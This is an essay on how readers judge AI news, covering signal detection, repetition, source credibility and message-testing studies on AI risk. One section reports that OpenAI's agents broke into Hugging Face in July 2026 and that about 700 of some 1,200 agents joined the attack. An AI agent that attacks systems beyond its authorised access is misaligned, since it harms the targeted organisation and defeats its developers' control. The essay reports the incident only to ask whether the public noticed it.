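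If H is the share of important stories she flags and F is the share of other stories she flags, the usual measures are

discernment: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. A reader who flags 80% of important stories and 20% of the others has a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0, which means she has no bias toward or against flagging. A negative c means she flags stories readily, and a positive c means she flags them sparingly.

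She sounds like a good judge, but most of what she flags won't matter if important stories are rare. Suppose only 2% of AI stories matter. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged story is one of them:

P(matters | flagged) = (0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.2) ≈ 7.5%

The 2% is an assumption for this example. The table shows what would happen to four readers who each saw 1,000 stories, 20 of which matter.

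| Reader | d′ | Important stories flagged | Other stories flagged | Share of flagged stories that matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 80% of important stories and 20% of others | 1.68 | 16 | 196 | 7.5% |
| Same discernment, flags readily (95% and 48%) | 1.68 | 19 | 475 | 3.8% |
| Same discernment, flags sparingly (50% and 5%) | 1.68 | 10 | 45 | 18% |
| Better discernment (80% and 5%) | 2.49 | 16 | 49 | 25% |

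The second and third readers are equally good at telling important stories from unimportant ones. Their friends will think one gullible and the other shrewd, but the one who seems shrewd misses half of the important stories. Telling people to be more skeptical of AI news, or more worried by it, moves them between those two rows. They reach the last row only by getting better at judging which stories matter.

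AI news still has value for the first reader, even though about twelve of every thirteen stories that catch her eye turn out not to matter. A story she flags is nearly four times as likely to be important as a story picked at random, and only four of the 788 stories she ignored mattered.

She judges stories just as well when there is more coverage, but she has limited time. If she can read only 50 of her 212 flagged stories and picks them at random, she will read about four important ones. If outlets publish another 1,000 stories, none of them important, she will flag 412 in total, and her 50 will include only about two important ones. But if the extra thousand included 20 important stories, as the first thousand did, she would still read about four. On these assumptions, volume hides what matters only when the number of unimportant stories grows faster than the number of important ones.

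Repeated coverage of an event can also help a reader notice it. If one article in 1,000 reports an incident, someone who reads 50 at random has a 5% chance of seeing it. If 30 articles report it, her chance is almost 80%. This is the best argument for the optimists, but it applies only to events that editors have already recognized as important.

A filter can help even more. Suppose a trusted journalist is as discerning as the first reader, and her errors are independent of the reader's. They would agree in flagging about 52 stories, and about 13 of those would matter. The reader could get through nearly all 52 in the time it took her to find four important stories alone. If both flag whatever everyone is talking about, the second flag adds nothing. And if the journalist passes on only alarming stories or only comforting ones, the reader will see a distorted selection, even if every story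 in it is accurate.

Readers seem fairly good at telling true news from false. In 2025 Jan Pfänder and Sacha Altay pooled experiments in which nearly 200,000 people had judged news headlines. People rated true news as much more accurate than false news, and they were more inclined to doubt true stories than to believe false ones. But judging importance is a different skill. Experimenters also often show people about as many true headlines as false ones, and finding 20 important stories among 1,000 is much harder.

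### Attention, repetition and false alarms

Even a discerning reader may not use her judgment on every headline. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand pooled 20 experiments, with almost 27,000 participants, on whether prompting people to think about accuracy changes what they share. Researchers prompt some participants, for example by asking them to judge the accuracy of one unrelated headline, and then ask everyone which stories they would share. The prompts reduced people's willingness to share false headlines by about 10% compared with unprompted participants. The prompts didn't teach anyone new facts, so some participants must have been able to spot a false headline but weren't trying. The effect is small, though, and people would still share most of the false stories they would have shared without a prompt.

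In 1977 the psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate how likely plausible statements were to be true, in three sessions two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session. The students' ratings of these repeated statements rose over the sessions, whether the statements were true or false. Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect*. In 2010 Alice Dechêne and colleagues combined dozens of such studies and found an average effect of about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, which is moderate for psychology.

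Repeating a false claim can make people more inclined to believe it, even when they know better. Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that even people who could name the kilt when asked were more inclined to believe that a sari is the pleated skirt worn by Scots after the claim was repeated. The usual explanation is that a familiar sentence is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

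Repetition makes statements more believable whether they are true or false, so in signal detection terms it mostly changes response bias. Someone who has read fifty times that AI will kill everyone, or that language models are only autocomplete, may come to find the claim plausible without having seen any evidence. Familiarity would be a reasonable guide if true claims circulated more than false ones, but nobody can yet say which forecasts about superintelligence are true.

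**False alarms.** People also worry that too many warnings will teach the public to ignore them. Tornado warnings offer some of the best evidence, because it is easy to check whether a tornado came. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm rates. They estimated that a tornado would kill between 12% and 29% more people where the rate was one standard deviation higher. This suggests that people who had sheltered for nothing were slower to shelter again.

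Later surveys suggest the opposite. In 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto reported on 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. The residents' beliefs about how often warnings were false didn't match their counties' records, and those who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they would take shelter. What people tell a survey may differ from what they do, so the data on deaths deserve more weight. But the surveys make it harder to assume that every false alarm reduces public trust.

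About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but going to the basement still makes sense because a few minutes there are a minor inconvenience compared with being caught upstairs in a tornado. A warning can be worth heeding even when it is probably wrong. Warnings about AI are harder to learn from because many have no date. After each quiet year, a skeptic may count another false alarm, while the person who gave the warning says the danger hasn't arrived yet.

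### Avoidance, trust and news creators

The effects of the volume of AI news may also depend on how many people still read it. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* (2026), an annual study, covers news audiences in 48 markets. Its lead author, Jim Egan, and a co-author, Richard Fletcher, discuss the results in the institute's *Our podcast* (2026).

Reportedly, 42% of people sometimes or often avoid the news, the same share as in 2025 but up from 29% in 2017. The share of people who say they are interested in news has fallen by about 15 points in five years, from nearly two thirds to less than half. Egan attributes this partly to competition for people's time from everything else on their phones, and partly to disillusionment and anxiety about events.

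This sounds like overload, and AI stories may add to it, but the survey doesn't show that they do. The researchers asked how well the media covered six big stories, none of them about AI: the cost of living, Ukraine, the Middle East, climate change, immigration and Donald Trump's second presidency. Someone who avoids the news because of a war will also miss the AI stories, however many there are.

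Trust has fallen too. In 2026, 37% said they trusted most news most of the time, down from 40% a year earlier. Trust fell significantly in 29 of the 48 markets and rose in only one. Trust in individual news organizations has mostly fallen less. Fletcher suspects that people increasingly find news through social media, which they trust less, and that established outlets are becoming less central to what they think of as "the news". If so, readers still have sources they trust but come across them less often.

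Few people leave all the filtering of news to creators, individuals who report or comment on the news online. Some 27% of people get news from creators each week, but only 13% say creators meet most or all of their needs, and only 3% rely on creators alone. People who follow creators use more traditional news sources on average than people who don't, perhaps because creators lead them to those sources or because people who love news consume more of everything. The survey can't show how much influence a creator has on a particular subject, and someone who gets election news from three newspapers might get all her AI news from one YouTube channel.

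Whether people feel there is too much AI news is a separate question. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in September 2025 that she had half expected Americans to feel this way, since she sees so many headlines about AI. When Pew asked, only 21% said people were making a bigger deal of AI than it really is. Another 36% said people were describing it about right, and 36% said people were making it a smaller deal than it is. This is evidence against widespread fatigue in 2025, but it doesn't measure fatigue directly, because someone can believe that AI is a huge subject and be sick of reading about it.

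### Did the Hugging Face break-in reach the public?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, neither company knew about it at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. If an event that important doesn't reach the public, less dramatic evidence is unlikely to.

The news came out in stages. The attack took place between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company discovered on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. On August 26 METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The August headlines gave people who had missed the news in July another chance to see it, but those who had seen the July headlines might have skipped the later ones as old news and missed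 how many agents took part.

Awareness of the break-in was nevertheless low in focus groups held by the research firm Engagious. Then, in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on September 20, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and greater oversight. Together, the results suggest that the public heard what famous people said but missed the break-in, as the pessimists would predict. That would be worrying, because the break-in is better evidence about what AI systems do than a chief executive's call for a slowdown, which mostly shows what he wants people to do.

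The comparison is too loose to prove this. A focus group is a few people chosen by a researcher, so it can't show what share of the country knows something. The questions also differed. Remembering a particular hack is harder than saying yes when a pollster describes some news and asks whether one has followed it. People may also say yes because it sounds responsible. And the poll took place less than two weeks after Coxon's post, when AI was getting a lot of news coverage.

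Pollsters could do better by asking the same people about both stories and about an invented incident. Suppose 45% say they have heard of the break-in and 25% say the same of the invented incident. If a quarter of the people who know nothing about the real break-in also claim to have heard of it, then about 27% really have, because 27% plus a quarter of the remaining 73% is about 45%. The same correction would turn 69% into about 59%. The public might still know much more about the call for a slowdown than about the break-in, but the gap between the two figures would then be a better measure of that difference.

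The famous presenters may also have drawn attention to the break-in. Coxon cited it as a reason for his warning, so some people probably first heard of it because of the fuss about him, which means a source cue led them to the content.

### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

Heavy coverage of some evidence about AI might hide other evidence. Many critics think talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, deepfakes and misinformation. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued this in Scientific American in 2023. They also complained that too much AI research comes from companies, or from academic groups with disproportionate industry funding, and that much of it is full of hype.

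In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether this happens to individual readers. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

The researchers divided each sample into four main groups. Three groups each saw five headlines with short opening texts, about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, and the fourth saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. In the first study, participants then rated what AI could do. The researchers suspected that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so the second study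 asked separately how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much impact they would have. The third study asked all three questions.

The extinction headlines did make people take existential risk more seriously. After five headlines, ratings of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe rose on a five-point scale by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range.

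The headlines didn't make people think AI was less able to cause immediate harm. Ratings of that ability rose by 0.18 in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third could easily be chance once the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. They needed to adjust because they had registered 69 hypotheses. Even if the headlines had no effect, a 5% threshold would produce three or four apparent findings by chance.

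One result does favor the critics. In the second study, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the adjustment, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cutoff. But in the larger third study, the same rating was 0.11 points higher, which is indistinguishable from no change. If extinction headlines regularly lowered this rating, the drop should probably have appeared again, though the third study doesn't prove that the earlier drop was a fluke.

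Participants consistently thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes described the result cautiously, saying that talk of distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones.

The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which a person who worries more about extinction has less worry left for deepfakes. They can't show what a year of such headlines would do. The participants also read what the researchers gave them, whereas at home they might have read the extinction story and skipped the one about deepfakes. And they took part long before the public alarm of September 2026.

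Critics can also make the argument about institutions. A person can worry about two things at once, but a front page has limited space, and grant money spent on one project can't be spent on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

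*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions one version of the distraction argument, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract people from present harms. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction. Even if the talk did bring in money, critics would still need to show that the money made anyone neglect present harms. The paper takes more seriously the possibility that technology executives distract from those harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves, although they could distract people just as well by calling AI harmless.

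Researchers could look at newspapers from September 2026, when Coxon's post put extinction in the headlines. If there were fewer stories about fraud, deepfakes and biased decisions than in August, that would support the critics, especially if the same happened after other surges. If the number of those stories held steady or rose, the extinction stories probably displaced other topics.

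## Whether the presenter or the substance changes minds

If people became more worried about AI after Coxon cited the Hugging Face break-in, either he or the break-in may have changed their minds. Researchers can separate the two influences by giving people the same text under different names, or different texts under the same name, and comparing what they believe afterwards. Psychologists were running such experiments long before the arguments about language models, and their results give a baseline for the studies of AI.

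### The same article under two names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, had students in a Yale history course read short articles on four disputed subjects. One was whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Some students read that article attributed to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and others read the same article attributed to *Pravda*, the newspaper of the Soviet Communist Party. In an earlier survey, 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy. The other subjects were antihistamines, a steel shortage and the future of movie theaters, each with one source that most students trusted and one that most didn't.

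Every article came in a version for and a version against, so the more trusted source was not always on the same side. The students gave their opinions five days before reading, in what looked like an unrelated survey, then again right after reading and once more four weeks later. Only 61 students attended all three sessions, but each had read four articles, which gave Hovland and Weiss 244 readings to compare.

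| | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Net change right after reading | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| Net change four weeks later | 12.3% | 14.0% |
| Quiz answers correct right after reading | 84.0% | 81.5% |

Net change is the share of readings after which students moved toward the article's conclusion, minus the share after which they moved away from it. At first, net change was more than three times as large for articles with trusted names as for those with distrusted names. Students learned about as many facts from the distrusted sources but were less willing to accept their conclusions. The name also affected how they judged the reasoning. Among students who already agreed with an article, 72% thought the facts justified its conclusion when they saw a trusted name, compared with 51% when they saw a distrusted one.

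The source mattered much more on some topics than on others. Oppenheimer's name produced a net change of 36% on submarines, while *Pravda*'s produced none. On movie theaters, a gossip columnist produced slightly more net change than *Fortune* magazine. One possible reason is that the history students knew a lot about movies and very little about reactors. But each figure comes from only about 30 readings, and Hovland and Weiss didn't investigate why the topics differed.

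A student who couldn't check the engineering had good reason to believe Oppenheimer over *Pravda*, so the result doesn't mean the students were foolish. It also leaves open whether Oppenheimer's name made the article more persuasive or *Pravda*'s made it less so, because nobody read the articles without a named source.

Pornpitakpan (2004), in *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility*, reviewed five decades of research. Credible sources were generally more persuasive, but in some conditions their credibility made them less so. In a 1978 experiment, Brian Sternthal, Ruby Dholakia and Clark Leavitt found that people who already favored a proposal supported it more strongly when a less credible speaker argued for it than when a more credible one did, perhaps because they felt the case needed their help. If the same happens with AI, a famous scientist's warning could do less than a stranger's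 to strengthen the views of people who are already worried.

### The sleeper effect

Four weeks after the Yale students read the articles, the trusted sources had lost about half their effect and the distrusted ones had roughly doubled theirs. When a message that people first discounted becomes more persuasive with time, psychologists call it the *sleeper effect*. Carl Hovland and other colleagues had already noticed it during the Second World War, when an army propaganda film changed American soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days.

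Hovland and Weiss suggest that the students remembered the arguments but gradually stopped connecting them with the source that had made them doubtful. After four weeks, 55% of the students who hadn't agreed with a distrusted source to begin with could still name it when the questionnaire asked, but they may not have thought of it when they gave their opinions.

This could happen with claims about AI too. A reader may dismiss Hubinger's 10% because his employer is about to sell shares, and a month later remember the figure but not her reason for dismissing it. She could also remember Huang's "0 per cent chance" after forgetting that he sells chips.

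Other researchers had so much trouble reproducing the sleeper effect that two psychologists asked in 1974 whether it was time to lay it to rest. Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues then ran 17 experiments and found the effect mostly when people learned of the reason for doubt after reading the message, not before. Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín pooled the research in 2004 and reached the same conclusion about the order. They also found that both the arguments and the reason for doubt had to make a strong impression at first. On social media, people usually see a post before the replies that question its author's motives, which is the order that makes a sleeper effect more likely.

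Warning people beforehand may not fully protect them either. Rebecca Grady, Peter Ditto and Elizabeth Loftus tested warnings on fake political headlines in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (2021). The warnings helped at first, but within two weeks people's belief in the headlines had risen again, even when the warning had come before the headline. Discounting the claims of a speaker with something to gain may therefore work less well than it seems to at the time, because the listener has to remember to keep doing it.

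### When arguments matter more than the speaker

The Yale students had to rely on either the name or the facts in a single article, and both sides had equally good facts. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, varied the quality of the arguments as well. They told 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri that the university was considering a new exam that students would have to pass to graduate. Each student listened to a recording in favor of the exam.

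Some recordings made eight strong arguments, such as that scores on standardized tests had recovered at universities with the exam. Others made eight weak ones, such as that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious job. Some students heard that the report came from a commission chaired by a Princeton professor, and others that it came from a high school class. To vary how much the exam mattered to the students, the researchers told half of them that it might begin the following year and the rest that it might begin in ten years, long after they had left.

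The table gives the average effect of better arguments and of a better source on students' attitudes to the exam, calculated from the group averages and measured in standard deviations.

| | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments instead of weak ones | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Expert source instead of high school class | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Students who might have to take the exam paid attention to the arguments, and the commission's prestige made almost no difference to them. When the exam was ten years away, the source mattered about twice as much as the arguments.

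Chaiken (1980) had found a similar pattern with likability. People who cared about an issue were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, whether or not they liked the speaker. People who cared less were more persuaded by a likable speaker, however many arguments he gave. But Petty and colleagues point out that someone can notice that a message has many arguments without thinking about any of them, so Chaiken's careful listeners may have been using another rule of thumb. So they kept the number of arguments at eight and varied the quality.

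They called an argument "strong" if it had made other students think mostly favorable thoughts in an earlier trial. An argument can pass that test and still be wrong. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people who care about an issue respond to convincing arguments, but it can't show that they respond to correct ones. It also doesn't address Alexander's worry about his own reaction to Velikovsky.

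Strong arguments also improved the students' opinion of the speaker. On an 11-point scale, the students rated his qualifications 7.6 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones. Whether the arguments were credited to the commission or the high school class made a smaller difference, 6.8 versus 5.7. A listener who says she believes an AI researcher because he is an expert may partly mean that she found his arguments good.

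It isn't clear which group of students someone reading about AI resembles. Hubinger's warning covers the next ten years, and a ten-year delay was enough to make the exam seem remote. But the students expected to have left by then, whereas most readers expect to be alive in ten years. The students also knew enough about exams to judge the arguments, and few people know enough about recursive self-improvement to judge arguments about it.

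In another review, published in 2010, Kumkale, Albarracín and Paul Seignourel found that the effect of a source's credibility depended on people's ability and motivation to think only when they had no opinion beforehand and couldn't form one from the message. In those cases the effect soon faded. Many people must be in that position when they first hear about superintelligence.

The differences in these experiments are also larger than a campaigner should expect outside a laboratory. Petty and colleagues deliberately chose very good and very bad arguments. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* compiles many earlier reviews of experiments that compared two versions of a message, and concludes that the choice of version usually makes little difference to how persuasive the message is.

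### An argument about music

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes surveys meant to find out which arguments about AI risk convince ordinary Americans. The organization surveyed about 570 people in four rounds, 500 of them in the largest. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

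One of the eleven arguments was a control. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it only claimed that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling, though it came third from last in changing their estimates of the risk. They may have rated it highly because they agreed with the statement about music, without thinking that it had anything to do with extinction. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge an argument about AI by how many people call it compelling.

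The real arguments had little effect either. In the largest round, 65% of people gave the same estimate twice, 20% raised theirs and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If people were equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, a gap as large as the one between the 20% and the 15% would still occur about one time in 15.

Including counterarguments had a larger effect. In the first round, AI Impacts listed some under every argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. A split that uneven would happen by chance only about one time in 80. After AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall, although the rounds also took place at different times with different people. A commenter suggested answering each counterargument as well, which might reverse the result again. These shifts don't reflect well on the public's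 judgment, but the participants were responding to something in the text, because no new speaker was introduced.

The argument that experts are worried was the least effective at raising people's estimates. AI Impacts finds this interesting because people who warn about extinction constantly cite experts. The result seems like evidence that the public doesn't care what experts think.

But participants read in the argument that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction, and their own initial estimates were much higher, averaging 24%, with a median of 11%. The commenter thinks that people moved their answers toward the 5% they had just read, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. A participant who had said 20%, for example, might go down to 10%.

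She might also lower her estimate because she trusts experts and has just learned that they are less worried than she is. In that case, the result would show deference to experts rather than indifference. AI Impacts could test these explanations by giving some people the same 5% from a source that nobody trusts. If their estimates fell just as far, anchoring would be the better explanation.

AI Impacts calls the survey small and scrappy, and didn't check it carefully for errors. About 45 people read each argument in the largest round, too few to rank eleven arguments reliably. People also gave lower probabilities with buttons than with a slider or a text box, perhaps because buttons for "less than 1%" and "1 to 5%" made a low answer seem acceptable.

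### Executives' warnings and a real incident

Campaigners have also compared warnings from famous people with evidence of actual events. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial up or down as they hear things they like or dislike.

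In late July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the Hugging Face break-in. Engagious reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that many people were horrified and no longer saw catastrophic risks as fearmongering.

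The change fits what Petty and colleagues found, since the break-in gave people something to think about, while the executives' warnings relied mostly on who was giving them. It may also reflect attitudes to these executives more than the effect of source cues in general. Conservatives who distrust Altman might have listened to a general or a pastor. On this evidence, the executives' names worked for one group but not the other, so we can't conclude that names have no effect.

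Engagious also changed several other things between the rounds and didn't assign people to the scripts at random. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which hadn't persuaded participants who used AI and felt no dumber, with a claim that AI is dehumanizing, which did much better. It also began to admit that the dangers sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Any of these changes could have made the second script more convincing.

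The summary gives neither the size of the groups nor the name of their funder. It recommends "a compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails", so it reads like advice for a campaign. Engagious sells this kind of work and tells clients they can proceed "knowing that your message will work", which gives it a reason to report that a message worked. It also tested an optimistic script about AI and found the arguments weak. People didn't believe the promises about health, food and the economy. But anyone who wants the safety script to win has little reason to write a strong opposing one.

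Consultants test reassuring messages too. Teneo's *Persuasion with precision* describes a British test in which only one of several arguments for AI measurably changed opinion, raising support from 45% to 56%. Testing many arguments and reporting the best one tends to overstate its effect, because the top result is usually due partly to chance. The effect of the most successful warning about AI may be overstated for the same reason.

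Participants in the first Engagious round supported all six policies presented to them, such as incident reporting and a mandatory off switch for AI, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Neither the executives nor the break-in seems to have been necessary to win that support.

### Quotations without names

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, asked voters about real statements by Pope Leo XIV, Senator Josh Hawley, Altman, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and David Sacks. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned to keep states free to regulate AI. About 60% agreed with the pope that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment". Fewer agreed with Hawley's charge that AI works against the working man (44%), Altman's hopes for scientific progress (38%), Sacks's call to cut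 red tape (35%), or Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation (32%).

Toscano and Stone removed the names from the quotations, so voters didn't know when they were agreeing with the pope. The poll therefore measures what people think of the statements alone. It can't show whether Americans trust the pope more than Silicon Valley, or whether adding a name would help or hurt a statement. Hawley's sentence might have gained support among Republicans and lost it among Democrats if people had known it was his. Showing a second group the same quotations with the names would have measured this directly.

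The comparison isn't quite fair, even as a test of content. The pope's sentence is a call for justice and reverence for life, which few people oppose, while Andreessen's is a claim that AI may be the best thing civilization has ever made. Someone could agree with the pope and still share all of Andreessen's hopes.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) also varied the message but not the speaker. It tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about risks to jobs and children were most likely to make people want to act. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. In the AI Impacts survey, too, arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand raised people's estimates more than arguments about dangerous new agents did.

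Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. The message test can't show which explanation is right, and people may simply have found extinction unlikely. The researchers work for organizations that want the public to demand action on AI. They were looking for messages that would mobilize people, and such messages aren't necessarily true. They ran their test before the break-ins of 2026 gave campaigners a more concrete story to tell.

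Their paper also has some evidence on famous presenters. Well-known people have issued many warnings about extinction since ChatGPT appeared, yet Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025. They rose when newspapers reported on suicides that families linked to chatbots. Searches are a crude measure of concern, because Hinton can convince someone who never searches for regulation. But if warnings from famous people were enough to interest the public in regulation, searches should have risen more before then.

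### A talk at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. After 13 minutes he sat down with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, for a longer conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments. The audience then asked questions.

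*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on the 89 audience members who answered surveys both before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similar loss of human power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, because people had to choose between ranges and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next.

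The least informed people changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who said they had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised theirs and two lowered them. Either the arguments or the presenter could explain this difference, since the experts had presumably heard the arguments before and had probably heard of Soares too. Newcomers encountered the arguments and a confident author on the same evening, so the survey can't show which had more effect.

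There was also no comparison group. In the AI Impacts survey 35% of people changed their answers within a few minutes, and at Harvard 39% did, so some of the changes may have been noise. But the direction was much more consistent at Harvard. Twenty-nine people raised their answers and six lowered them, compared with roughly four up for every three down in the AI Impacts survey, so something about the event probably made people more worried.

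Some attendees may have said so only because they felt they should. They had just listened to a man who thinks everyone may die, and then answered the same questions again, though anonymously. People who go to a talk with that title also aren't typical, and half of them had put the risk at about 50% or more before it began. Kestin and Soares asked how familiar people were with the subject only after the talk, which could have affected their answers. Soares also had an interest in finding that his talk worked. Repeating the survey at a talk by a persuasive skeptic, with an equally willing audience, would show whether newcomers are persuaded by arguments that AI may cause extinction in particular or by whoever is speaking.

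### Scientists and journalists as messengers

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) varied the message and the messenger independently in a nationally representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Some participants read that AI saves energy and helps to cut emissions, and others read that it uses as much energy as whole countries. The information came from either a scientist or a journalist. A control group read nothing.

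Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The control group's average was 8.5, and the table shows how far each message moved ratings from that average.

| Message | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The two messages left people about 50 points apart, while changing the messenger moved them by two points at most. The bad news also affected views that had little to do with energy. It lowered people's ratings of AI's effect on humanity by about 10.5 points and made them more likely to favor environmental regulation of AI companies.

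The messenger made a difference to only one of the many outcomes the researchers measured. Good news from a scientist made people somewhat keener on refrigerators with AI than good news from a journalist did. With so many outcomes measured, this one difference is probably due to chance.

This is the best evidence that substance matters more, because the researchers assigned people to messages and messengers at random. But they made the messages as different as possible and the messengers quite similar. The journalist was reporting what scientists had found, so the information came from scientists either way. Hovland and Weiss compared Oppenheimer with *Pravda*, and they might also have found no effect of the messenger if they had compared him with a reporter who quoted him.

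The topic may also have made the substance matter more, because people can understand a claim about electricity use and form an opinion from the text more easily than they can with a claim about superintelligence. The researchers measured opinions right after people read the message, so they don't know whether the effect lasted.

A Chinese experiment used a wider range of messengers. In April 2026, 635 adults each spent 40 seconds looking at an invented post on Weibo, a Chinese social network (Zhang, 2026, *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*). The post described either a visible or an invisible risk of AI and came from one of six sources: scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media, popular science influencers or an AI system. Participants rated how credible the information was and how much they feared AI. They also rated their trust in AI and in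 science before and after seeing the post.

Singh and Baker disagree about whether people take a warning more seriously when an AI company gives it against its own apparent interest, and this design could test that. But with about 106 people per source, it would reliably detect only fairly large differences between any two sources, of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more.

### Labels and accusations of bias

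If people disregard who wrote a text, telling them that an AI wrote it should not change how much it persuades them. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Isabel Gallegos and colleagues tested this on 1,601 Americans. Everyone read a short AI-written case for a policy, such as paying salaries to college athletes. The researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

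The texts moved people's support for the policies by almost ten percentage points on average. The labels had no significant effect on that shift, although 92% of participants said they believed them. Some participants saw no label, which provided the neutral group that Hovland and Weiss lacked. Compared with that group, people were not noticeably more persuaded when the text was credited to a human expert, or less persuaded when it was credited to an AI.

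Gallegos and colleagues picked subjects that few people had strong political feelings about, and they described the author as an expert in both labels. Telling people that a lobbyist or a political opponent had written the text might have had a larger effect. Opinions of AI may also have changed since 2024. Older people already reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) gave people a much stronger reason to distrust the source. In December 2025 and January 2026 they recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that immigrants take jobs from natives one for one. Each person discussed the belief over three rounds with ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to argue for the economists' view and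 stay truthful.

Before the conversation, some people read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from data that favored the other party. The strongest version also showed Democrats a picture of Altman with Trump, and Republicans a picture of him with Nancy Pelosi. A control group saw no warning.

In the control group, which received no warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, so the accusation removed 28% of the effect (margin of error 16% to 40%). In the control group, 34% of people gave up the belief completely, compared with 22% after the strongest warning. The researchers found no clear difference between Democrats and Republicans.

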